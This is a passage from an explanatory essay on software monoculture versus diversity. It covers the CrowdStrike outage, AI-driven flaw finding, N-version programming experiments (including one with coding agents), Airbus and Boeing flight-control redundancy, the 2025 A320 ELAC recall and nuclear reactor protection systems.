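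On July 19 CrowdStrike sent out a file containing a rule that required a particular value in the 21st input. Its checking tool passed the rule because the tool relied on a definition that specified 21 inputs. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later.

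Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's faulty update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Yet airlines canceled nearly 7,000 flights, and hospitals, banks and emergency call centres lost their systems (Raghavan and Schneier, *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, 2024). Microsoft attributes the wide disruption to the use of CrowdStrike by many organizations that run critical services. A regulator who looked only at CrowdStrike's share of all Windows computers would not have identified a monoculture.

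Mac and Linux computers were unaffected because the faulty file was for the Windows version of Falcon, so variety in operating systems limited the damage even among customers of the same security company. Windows computers were also unaffected if they were offline during the 78 minutes or had a version of Falcon from before February. CrowdStrike let customers stay one or two versions behind the latest release, but that setting applied only to the program itself. Rule files went to both old and new versions, so customers who had staggered their upgrades could still have all their Windows computers crash at once.

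CrowdStrike has since begun sending rule files to a small group first and widening the release if nothing goes wrong. If it had started with 1% of the affected computers and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A staged release gives much of the protection of diversity while everyone keeps using the same product, but it delays files meant to counter new threats quickly.

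The CrowdStrike outage does not show whether customers would be safer with more security vendors to choose from. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did Concentration Exacerbate the CrowdStrike Outage?* argues that failures could be more frequent with more vendors. That may well be true, but more frequent failures can still do less harm if each one takes down fewer computers.

### Repairing the computers

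Uniformity made the diagnosis easy because the same file had crashed every affected computer, and the same repair instructions applied almost everywhere. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to work with customers and compared approaches with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses. It also released a recovery tool for personal computers, servers and virtual machines. By July 29, about 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online, close to the normal level.

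Applying the fix was much slower than finding it, because many of these computers crashed before they could download anything. Stanford University IT's *CrowdStrike Outage Affecting Windows Computers Worldwide* told users that a computer might download the fix by itself after as many as 15 to 20 restarts. Otherwise somebody had to start it in a special mode and remove the file. heise online's *CrowdStrike outages* attributes the severity of the failure mainly to this need for physical access. Some organizations that used BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, also had to find a recovery key for each machine, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*.

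If 10,000 of an organization's computers crash at once and each takes 15 minutes to fix, the repairs require 2,500 hours of work. Fifty technicians would need more than six working days. If the same 10,000 crashes were spread over a year, there would be about 27 a day, and one technician could handle them. The total labor is the same, but when the computers all crash at once, most of the organization has to wait for repairs.

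### AI that finds software flaws

Charney and Ranum made their arguments when finding a flaw and turning it into an attack took scarce human skill. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to the model so that they could secure their software.

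A thorough inspection costs about the same whether a program has a thousand users or a hundred million. At $100,000, it costs $100 per user in the first case and a tenth of a cent in the second, which is a good reason to inspect widely used software first. An organization that maintains several programs for the same job has to inspect each one, sort the reports about it and repair it, as the software teams behind the cryptocurrency network Ethereum do.

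The opposing argument is that inspection will miss some flaws, and a missed flaw in common software still affects everyone who uses it. Rare software has had some protection because attackers ignore it, but it may lose that protection if AI makes attacks less expensive to prepare. eWeek's *On Beyond Monoculture* describes people who kept using an outdated web browser, Netscape Navigator 4.5, because new attacks didn't affect it, even though some pages didn't work. If an attack costs $500,000 to prepare and brings in $50 per victim, it is profitable only against software with more than 10,000 vulnerable users. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, the attack is profitable against a program with just over 100.

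Easier attacks also strengthen Charney's case that two operating systems would offer little protection, since an attacker could prepare for both with less effort. Diversity would protect against accidents as well as before, because a bad Windows update would still leave Linux computers running.

The size of AI's effect on these costs is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. The case for common software depends mostly on finding flaws before attackers do, so this result supports it less than the publicity around Glasswing might suggest. The forecast about rare software has better support, because exploiting flaws is part of what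 made attacks expensive, but it is still inferred from costs, not from a record of attacks.

Small suppliers can also use AI to inspect their own code. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A supplier with two programmers may now be able to afford an inspection it couldn't before, but it still has to repair what the inspection finds. Software that nobody maintains gets no benefit and is probably in the most danger.

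Faster exploitation also makes it riskier to install patches late. Slammer's victims had six months to install theirs, and organizations may now have much less time. Sending repairs to every computer immediately is risky too. CrowdStrike distributed a file that way, and it crashed 8.5 million computers. A supplier of common software therefore has to choose how long to test each repair on a small group of computers while the rest remain exposed to the flaw.

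## Experiments with independently written programs

**N-version programming** varies a program's logic, unlike address randomization. Several teams or AI agents work separately to write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on the same inputs, and a voter outputs the majority answer. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in 1978 as a software counterpart to the duplicated hardware that engineers already used.

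Suppose each of three versions fails on a fraction *p* of inputs. The vote goes wrong when at least two of them fail. A given pair fails while the third version works with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), there are three such pairs, and all three versions fail with probability *p*³. Adding these gives

P(majority fails) = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If each of the three programs fails on one input in 100 (*p* = 0.01), the system would fail on about one in 3,400.

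The formula multiplies the versions' failure probabilities, which is correct only if the versions fail independently. If all three fail on the same inputs, the voted system still fails on one input in 100. The difference mattered in the early 1980s because some proponents hoped that voting would make up for less testing of each version. One suggested that hobbyist programmers could supply the versions by mail order.

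### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, write the decision-making part of a hypothetical missile defense system in Pascal. The program takes up to 100 radar echoes, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and determines whether to launch an interceptor.

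The students received 15 worked examples and instructions not to discuss the project with one another. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program so that the screening would not remove the same errors from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs, which they estimated a real system would take about 20 years to encounter. They compared the 241 results that each program produced per input with those of a heavily tested reference program, and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

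The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that recalculates the statistics, calculates that 127 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. At least three programs failed together on 704 inputs, and eight failed together on two.

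Programs written 3,000 miles apart also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures, given their individual failure rates, would have been 0.3.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are on a line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but these students tested for only one of the two. The oversight caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second program failed, so did the first. Knight and Leveson did not think ambiguity in the specification caused any of the common faults, since the specification had already been cleaned up in an earlier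 experiment.

Voting still reduced failures, from 700 inputs in a million for the average single program to about 40 for the average three-version system. Given the programs' individual failure rates, the average three-version system would have failed on about one input in a million if the failures had been independent.

### The dispute

Avizienis and several of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) objected that the student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were not proper N-version programming. They wanted stricter development rules and more testing, which they expected to remove most of the faults. In the UCLA group's own experiment, with six programs in six languages, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*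 that a voter compares outputs, not faults, and that programs with quite different faults can fail on the same input. The UCLA group also had not published the failure rates needed to test for independence.

A NASA group led by David Eckhardt later tested 20 programs from four universities in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, this study also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Voting among the programs again cut the average failure rate, this time from 0.6% to 0.02%.

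Another objection was that three different wrong answers from three versions should not count as a failure, because the voter finds no majority and so detects the error. Knight and Leveson counted this as a failure because the system has stopped doing its job. Which view is right depends on what the system can do next. An interceptor would miss its target if it waited, but a train can wait at a red signal, and Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed.

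Knight and Leveson also pointed out that the UCLA specification limited the variety it was supposed to encourage. It was 64 pages long, prescribed algorithms and listed intermediate results for the voter to compare, while their own specification was six pages long and left such choices to the programmer. Voting requires comparable outputs, but every additional value the voter compares takes a choice away from the programmers.

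The critics had no measurements showing that stricter methods produce independent failures, so Knight and Leveson had the better case on that question. But they rejected independence only for one small program, said the result might not extend to others, and did not claim that N-version programming is useless.

### Why separate programmers fail together

Eckhardt and Lee showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) that programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others to handle correctly.

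Imagine all the versions that programmers might write from a specification, and let *t*(*x*) be the proportion of them that fail on input *x*. If two versions come from this population at random, the chance that both fail on *x* is *t*(*x*)². For an input that also arrives at random, the chance of a joint failure is the average of *t*² over all inputs. Since the variance of *t* is the average of *t*² minus the square of the average,

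P(both fail) = mean(*t*)² + variance(*t*)

Assuming independence gives only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard and is positive otherwise, so in practice a calculation that assumes independence is too optimistic.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each with *t* = 0.1, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000 on average. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on one input in a million. In fact, they both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, which is one in 10,000 of all inputs, or 100 times as many. If one version has just failed, the input must be hard, so the chance that the other has failed too is 10% rather than 0.1%. Voting among three versions reduces failures from 1,000 per million inputs to 280, but would reduce them to about 3 if failures were independent.

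More versions usually help, though less than they would if versions failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, where a version fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs, it takes 17 versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, while five would be enough if failures were independent. On inputs that most programmers get wrong, adding versions makes the majority vote more likely to fail. If a single version has a 60% chance of failing on an input, a vote of three has about a 65% chance.

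This matters most when someone must show that a system is safe. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that a program must handle about 4,600 demands without failing to give 99% confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that two versions fail together at most once in a million demands would take about 4.6 million demands if the pair were tested directly. Testing each version on 4,600 demands and multiplying the two limits would take far fewer, but it assumes that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify that assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

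### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's programmers all draw on the same population of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that must work differently, for instance with different languages or testing methods, as Airbus required for some flight-control software. Each method has its own difficulty function, *t*A or *t*B, and the chance of a joint failure becomes

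P(both fail) = mean(*t*A) × mean(*t*B) + covariance(*t*A, *t*B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than independent versions would. In the earlier example, if each method had a different 1% of hard inputs, the versions would never fail together. If the methods shared half of their hard inputs, the joint failure rate would fall only by half, to 50 times the rate for independent versions.

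Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. A manager seldom knows which inputs are hard under each method, and the second method may produce worse programs overall, which can cancel the benefit.

They also warn that using different methods can be harmful when three versions vote. Suppose methods A and B always fail on one 1% of inputs, B and C on another 1%, and A and C on a third. Each version fails on 2% of inputs, but the vote fails on all 3%, because the two failing versions outvote the correct one. Three versions all written with method A would fail on only 2%.

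### Coding agents repeat the 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson's students each spent about 48 hours on their programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are AI models combined with software that lets them edit files and run programs. The researchers used five agent products (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models in all, and had each combination write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. They kept the original specification, the 15 worked examples, the 200 screening tests and the million random inputs.

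Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the screening. Of the other 21, 12 produced no usable program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer. Among the 48 that passed, 27 never failed on the million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

Comparing this excess with the apparently larger one from 1986 is misleading, because in both experiments one bad program accounts for most of the joint failures expected by chance. The worst AI-written version failed 10,469 times, and chance overlaps between its failures and those of the other versions make up about 85 of the 115 expected. That version was not among the 17 accepted Rust programs. Those 17 had 419 inputs on which at least two of them failed, compared with about five expected by chance.

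The main cause was a geometry error in how programs tested two of the 15 conditions, which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. If two points are 10 units apart and the third is 1 unit to the side of their midpoint, a circle with a radius of 5 contains all three, but the circle through them has a radius of 13.

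Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Their analysis only partly supports this, because they treat the circle error as a programming mistake. An ambiguity in the specification does explain a rarer error, in which two formulas for comparing angles are equivalent in exact arithmetic but give different answers under the program's rounding rule.

Using different programming languages did little to prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different agents helped slightly more. Pairs of faulty programs failed on exactly the same inputs 65% of the time when they came from the same agent and 55% of the time when they came from different agents. None of the 11 accepted programs from Codex failed, so using Codex alone would have worked better on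 this task than mixing several agents.

The researchers then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions and had the versions in each group vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. If the versions had failed independently, the average for a group would have been below one.

Much of the improvement came from outvoting the worst version, which accounted for more than half of all single-version failures. The other 47 versions averaged 173 failures each. No group of three failed more than 419 times, so voting protected well against an unusually bad program.

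Using three versions was less effective against the common error. About 68% of the triples had no failures, compared with 56% of single versions, so choosing three versions at random instead of one would have raised the chance of a flawless result by only about 12 percentage points. The remaining triples averaged 416 failures, close to the maximum, presumably because most of them contained two versions with the circle error.

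### Twelve models on 224 problems

An experiment with one specification cannot show how common such shared errors are. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues gave 224 programming-contest problems to twelve AI models. For each problem, each model wrote five programs for every combination of five languages and three prompt styles, about 200,000 in all. The researchers discarded the 41% that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem. Two-thirds of these tests were edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows.

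They counted a program or voting group as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. On this measure, average reliability was 0.88 for one version, 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. They also calculated how much voting would have added if the versions had failed independently. Three versions achieved 43% of that gain and five achieved 44%. With independent failures, five versions would have reached roughly 0.95.

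The gain depended mainly on whether the versions came from different models. The table gives the share of the independent gain that voting achieved.

| What the versions have in common | Three versions: same | Three versions: different | Five versions: same | Five versions: different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% | 42% | 44% |

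Asking one model for several programs is the easiest way to get them, but it was the least effective. Prompting made little difference, although one prompt told the model to find an unconventional solution. The best results came from combining GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least. Groups of three programs drawn from these two models achieved 59% of the gain expected if programs failed independently, and groups of five achieved 69%.

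Even so, no combination was more reliable than the best model alone. GPT-OSS scored 0.98 by itself, and the most reliable pairing, with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. Programs from a weaker model can outvote a correct program as well as a faulty one.

The researchers also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs made the same underlying mistake. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it. Different patterns of failure on one set of tests are therefore weak evidence that programs will fail differently on the next.

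Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems are a best case for independence, because their specifications are clear and each has one correct behavior. That is reasonable, but their choice of tests probably makes failures look less independent than they would be in ordinary use. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, which are probably a much smaller part of most programs' daily work than of the tests. They also left out the largest models of the time, and all twelve models are now well behind the best available. The stronger models in the study failed less like the others, so combining newer models may work better. But programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

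### What voting buys when versions are cheap

Together, the experiments support using several versions to guard against one bad program, but not relying on the vote to correct an error that many programmers, or many models, tend to make. How far a vote falls short also varies so much from task to task that an operator can't rely on a figure from someone else's experiment and has to test the voted system as a whole.

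A buyer could instead try to find one very good version. No triple in Ron and colleagues' experiment could improve on the 27 versions that never failed, but such versions are hard to identify. A program that fails 419 times in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. With 10,000 tests the chance falls to 1.5%, so longer testing would have removed most of the faulty versions. However, testers need correct answers to check the outputs against. Ron and colleagues had a reference program that supplied them, but a company writing new software usually doesn't.

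Cheap versions can help with that problem before the software enters service. Engineers can run many versions on the same inputs and investigate any disagreements. In the 2026 experiment, this would have exposed the circle error, which only some versions had. The engineers could then correct one program and install only that one. The comparison would still miss an error shared by all the versions, because their outputs would agree.

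The method used to compare candidate programs matters. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) describes a "popularity trap", in which choosing the program most like the others fails because models often write similar code that is wrong. *Semantic Voting* (2026) reports better results from running the programs and comparing what they do. Its best method beat a majority vote on output patterns by 19 to 52 percentage points. The choice of inputs made the largest difference, and inputs worked best when a model listed the kinds worth trying before generating any. In one test, letting the model reason for longer made the candidates less varied, and comparing their behavior then worked no better or slightly worse.

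AI has removed most of the cost of writing extra versions, but a voted system also has running costs. Every version uses computing power, and all of them must be changed and retested when the requirements change. The voter also has to tolerate harmless differences between outputs. Two correct programs may round a number differently, so Knight and Leveson gave all their students the same function for comparing numbers. An error in such a shared function, or in the voter itself, affects the whole system however many versions it has.

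Knight and Leveson expected that few projects could afford to duplicate all their software, and that engineers would reserve the technique for small, critical functions. That still makes sense, though cost is now less of an obstacle. A program that controls a floodgate may be short, rarely change and use little computing power, so an operator can reasonably run three versions from different developers, even if voting among them prevents only some of the failures. A large billing system changes constantly and its mistakes are easier to reverse, so the money would probably be better spent on better tests of a single version.

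## Flight control computers in Airbus and Boeing aircraft

Knight and Leveson expected engineers to reserve duplicated software for small, critical functions, and steering an airliner is one of them. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electronic signals to computers, which calculate how far to move the surfaces on the wings and tail. Sommerville (2004) points out in *Airbus flight control system* that these computers have no safe state to fall back on in flight. An aircraft has to keep flying even when two programs disagree, whereas a railway can stop its trains by turning the signals red.

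### One failure in a billion hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration's regulation *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Under the agency's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1*, such a failure must be extremely improbable, meaning it happens less than once in a billion flight hours on average, and no single failure may cause it. Section 25.4 also defines "extremely improbable" in words, as not expected during the whole operating life of all airplanes of a type.

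According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the figure of a billion comes from the target for all of an aircraft's systems together, which is less than one accident in 10 million hours. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, each must happen less than once in a billion hours.

In a proposal to revise its safety rules, the FAA defined a single failure to include any set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent, such as failures from a common cause. Under this definition, if one programming error can stop three identical computers, the three stoppages count as a single failure. Adding a fourth identical computer does not help, because the same error can stop it too.

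Meeting the limit requires a very small beta factor. Suppose three identical computers each fail once in 10,000 hours. If their failures were independent, all three would fail in the same hour about once in a trillion hours, far less often than the limit allows. With a beta factor of 1%, meaning that 1% of each computer's failures come from a cause that affects all three, they fail together once in a million hours, a thousand times too often. To meet the limit, shared causes could account for no more than one in 100,000 of each computer's failures.

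Hitt and Mulcare (2001) write in *Fault-Tolerant Avionics* that common-cause failures, including design errors copied into every unit, have replaced physical breakdowns as the main threat to flight control computers, because spare hardware handles breakdowns well. They cite an error in the arithmetic unit of a widely used microprocessor that gave wrong results although nothing in the chip had broken. Since engineers cannot find all such errors, they have dissimilar computers calculate the same output and compare the results.

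Testing is not a practical way to show that a program fails at most once in a billion hours. To show this with 99% confidence, engineers would have to run the program for about 4.6 billion hours without a failure, which would take a hundred test rigs more than 5,000 years of continuous running. Experience in service accumulates faster but still comes too late. About 11,300 Airbus A320-family aircraft are in operation, according to The National (2025). If each flew 3,000 hours a year, the whole fleet would need almost 30 years to reach a billion hours. In *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications*, Lala and Harper therefore rule out lifetime testing as a basis for certification, a regulator's formal finding that a product meets its requirements. They rely mainly on analytical models, simulations and proofs, with test data in support.

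Dissimilar computers don't fill this gap in the evidence, because separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. The rule about single failures is a stronger reason to use dissimilar computers, since an error in only one of an aircraft's two designs cannot stop every computer.

### Two kinds of computer in the A320

The A320, which entered service in 1988, has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler elevator computers (SECs). The ELACs normally control the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, and the elevators, the tail surfaces that tip the nose up or down. The SECs control the spoilers, which are panels on the wings, and can take over the elevators. The two kinds of computer came from different suppliers and have different processors and separately written software.

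Each computer also checks itself. A command part calculates the order to send to a control surface, a monitoring part makes its own calculation, and a comparator compares the two results. Sommerville describes this arrangement in the later A330 and A340, where different teams wrote the software for the two parts in different programming languages. If the results differ or do not arrive at the same time, control passes to another computer.

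When the two results disagree, there is no majority to show which is right, so the computer stops performing its functions. This is safe only if another computer can take over. The A330 and A340 have five flight control computers, any one of which can fly the aircraft. Both aircraft also have simpler control modes, and in the simplest, the pilot's commands reach the control surfaces without a computer modifying them.

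Engineers also have to decide how large a difference the comparator should tolerate. The comparator flags healthy computers as faulty if the tolerance is too small and misses real faults if it is too large. Lala and Harper report that choosing the tolerance caused considerable trouble in the F-16 fighter, whose four computing channels are only loosely synchronized.

The comparison also doesn't reveal an error when both programs correctly follow a bad specification. Sommerville attributes a runway overrun at Warsaw to the Airbus system's specification, and reported in 2004 that there was no evidence that the system's hardware or software had failed.

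### Nine processors and one program in the 777

Boeing's 777, which entered service in 1995, has three primary flight computers, called channels. Each channel contains three lanes, each with a different type of processor. A design error in one type would affect one lane in every channel and leave six of the nine processors working.

Boeing originally planned more variety than this. According to Lala and Harper, the initial concept used twelve processors of three types, each type with its own programming language (Occam, Ada or C). By 1994, when they wrote, the designers had reduced the number of processors to nine and settled on Ada alone. The design still used different processors, by then a Motorola 68040, an Intel 80486 and an AMD 29050, and different compilers, which translate source code into a processor's instructions, so the lanes run three translations of the same program.

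Using different processors and compilers for a single flight control program puts the variety in the parts that an aircraft maker is least able to check. Processors and compilers come from outside companies and are hard to inspect, but several independent designs are available. The maker is responsible for the program itself, and its engineers can read every line. Having a single program also leaves them less to review, test and correct.

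With a single program, however, a mistake in the source code is present in all nine lanes. Separate programs would probably have given some protection against it, as they did in Knight and Leveson's experiment with lightly tested programs. It is unknown how much voting would add to a program tested as heavily as the 777's, and three programs would have had to share the time available for testing.

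| Where the design error is | What it can affect in the A320 | What it can affect in the 777 |
|---|---|---|
| One type of processor | All computers of one kind | One lane in each channel |
| One program's source code | One part of each computer of one kind | All nine lanes |
| The specification | Possibly every computer | Possibly every computer |

The Space Shuttle varied the software, which Boeing kept the same. It had four identical main computers and a fifth with the same hardware but independently written software, and the crew could switch control to the fifth by hand. Lala and Harper also describe the computers that control jet engines, which come in identical pairs. Their designers could accept a lower standard because an aircraft can safely lose one of its engines. That argument works for random breakdowns but is weaker for design errors, because the other engines usually have the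 same software.

Redundancy can also make a system less reliable. Lala and Harper recall that early designers, who assumed that extra computers automatically made a system safer, could easily end up with one that failed more often than a single computer. The computers have to stay in step, agree on their inputs and keep errors from spreading between them, and mistakes in any of this can disable all of them.

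### The recall of November 2025

On October 30, 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancun to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet of altitude, according to NTSB Reports (2025), a site that republishes records of the US National Transportation Safety Board. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

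The movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to the other, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the BEA, France's accident investigation agency. JetBlue's maintenance report attributed the movement to the aircraft's second ELAC, which technicians replaced, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. The rest of the flight was uneventful, but the spare computers had not prevented the injuries.

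On November 28, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data essential to the flight controls. Airbus' alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), traces the weakness to ELAC B computers running software version L104. Earlier software for the ELAC B was not affected, nor was any version for another model, the ELAC E. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

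The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive the same day, and the FAA followed with its own. Airlines had to remove L104 from each affected aircraft before its next flight, but they could first fly it up to three times without passengers to reach a maintenance site. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes this as a temporary grounding of half the world's A320 family, ordered on a suspicion before investigators reached firm conclusions.

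The fix was to return to the previous software, L103+. On many aircraft, technicians could load it into both ELACs, which Airbus estimated would take three hours of labor. Some aircraft or computers could not accept new software that way, so technicians had to replace both ELACs with units that already contained L103+. Industry sources told The National that about two-thirds of the affected jets would be grounded only briefly, while hundreds might need new hardware and be out of service for weeks. Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident*, report that most of the jets needed only a simple update, unlike about 1,000 older ones.

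The modifications went faster than expected, according to Dawn's *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified* (2025). On December 1, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed them.

### What investigators have established since

The cause is still uncertain. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July 2026, still describes the ELAC malfunction as a "possible contributing factor" and the assessment behind it as preliminary. It keeps the ban on L104 for the affected aircraft but lets airlines install later versions as well as L103+. The safety board's investigation is still open, and its record also lists the design of the ELAC software as a possible factor.

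On a system safety mailing list, David Mentré asked how a software change could fix a problem caused by radiation. The safety specialist Peter Ladkin (2025) offered two possible explanations in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*. The computers supplied with L104 might have hardware that is more sensitive to radiation, or L104 might contain an instruction that reacts badly when a particular value is corrupted. The Airbus alert supports the software explanation, because on many aircraft technicians changed only the software. Neither the alert nor EASA's directive explains how a corrupted value could move the elevators despite the monitoring inside the computer.

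The recall also suggests that different suppliers do not always mean different software. Thales makes the ELAC, but it told Reuters that it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question, according to another message in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*. An operator who counts only the hardware manufacturers may therefore overestimate how many separate organizations contributed to a system.

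### A uniform fleet of diverse aircraft

Each A320 has flight control computers of different designs, but thousands of A320s share the same combination. The two ELACs in an affected aircraft also ran the same software version, so technicians had to change both. The SECs were a different design and needed no change, but the aircraft could not carry passengers while the ELACs ran suspect software.

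Regulators grounded 6,000 aircraft after solar radiation was suspected of disturbing one of them, because the others shared its software. Scott Charney had acknowledged the risk of a whole fleet being grounded when he used Southwest's all-737 fleet to defend standardization. In the CrowdStrike failure, by contrast, the fault itself crashed all the computers.

Some variety within the A320 fleet reduced the disruption. Jetstar had 34 affected aircraft out of 86 and canceled about 90 flights, according to CAPA's *South Pacific airlines report impacts from A320 Family ELAC software issue* (2025). The other 52 could keep flying, mostly because the aircraft differed in age and equipment. Computers with an old version of Falcon escaped the CrowdStrike crash in a similar way.

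Uniformity made the repair simple because regulators could name the software to remove and the software to install, and the same instructions worked for every airline. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 US aircraft needed the work, at a labor cost of $255 each, or $140,250 in all, excluding parts and canceled flights. Regulators had used the same method before, when an earlier US Department of Transportation directive required new ELACs or new software across the A318, A319, A320 and A321 to improve detection of blocked sensors.

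The repair also depended on having an older software version that airlines already knew. Installing it everywhere at once was less risky than sending out newly written software. But airlines gave up an improvement, since Airbus had developed L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight, according to AeroMorning.

In a uniform fleet, the lesson from each incident also applies to more aircraft. Suppose 6,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, and a flaw in their software causes an incident once in 20 million hours. If they all run one program, the first incident comes after about 13 months on average, and one repair removes the flaw from every aircraft. If they run four programs, each on 1,500 aircraft and each with a different flaw of this kind, it takes four incidents to expose all the flaws, and each flaw takes about four and a half years on average to cause its first incident.

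With four programs, each grounding would stop 1,500 aircraft instead of 6,000. But the single program is the better choice in this example, because one incident may kill everyone on board, which makes having fewer incidents more important than having smaller groundings. This holds only if the flaw appears on one aircraft at a time and investigators recognize it. If a date triggered the flaw, every computer would reach that date at the same moment, and all 6,000 aircraft could fail before anyone had learned from the first failure.

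## Digital protection systems in nuclear plants

Unlike an airliner in flight, a nuclear reactor can reach a safer state by shutting down. The reactor protection system monitors temperature, pressure, coolant flow and the number of neutrons in the core. If a reading crosses a set limit, the system automatically inserts the control rods, which stop the chain reaction. Engineers call this a trip. The fuel keeps producing heat after a trip, so related safety systems start emergency cooling and seal the containment building around the reactor.

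Modern designs commonly have four identical divisions, each with its own sensors, processors and power supply. The reactor trips, or shuts down automatically, when any two divisions signal for it. A single faulty division therefore cannot cause a mistaken shutdown or prevent a needed one, even while technicians are testing another. A trip is blocked only if at least three divisions fail. If each division fails independently on one demand in 1,000, this happens on about four demands in a billion.

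However, the divisions run copies of the same program, and in an accident they all receive similar readings. If 1% of each division's failures come from a defect that all four share, the system fails once in 100,000 demands, about 2,500 times as often as it would if the divisions failed independently.

Testing may not find a defect that every division shares. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, explains in its *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) that all but the simplest digital systems have too many possible ways to fail for anyone to test them fully. An unusual condition in the plant can then trigger the defect in every division, probably when the plant most needs protection. A shared defect can also make the divisions act when nothing is wrong.

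Digital equipment runs many functions on shared processors, according to the NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, so one defect may disable several functions. Older analog equipment can also have shared defects, but it usually has a separate circuit for each calculation.

### The four points of 1993

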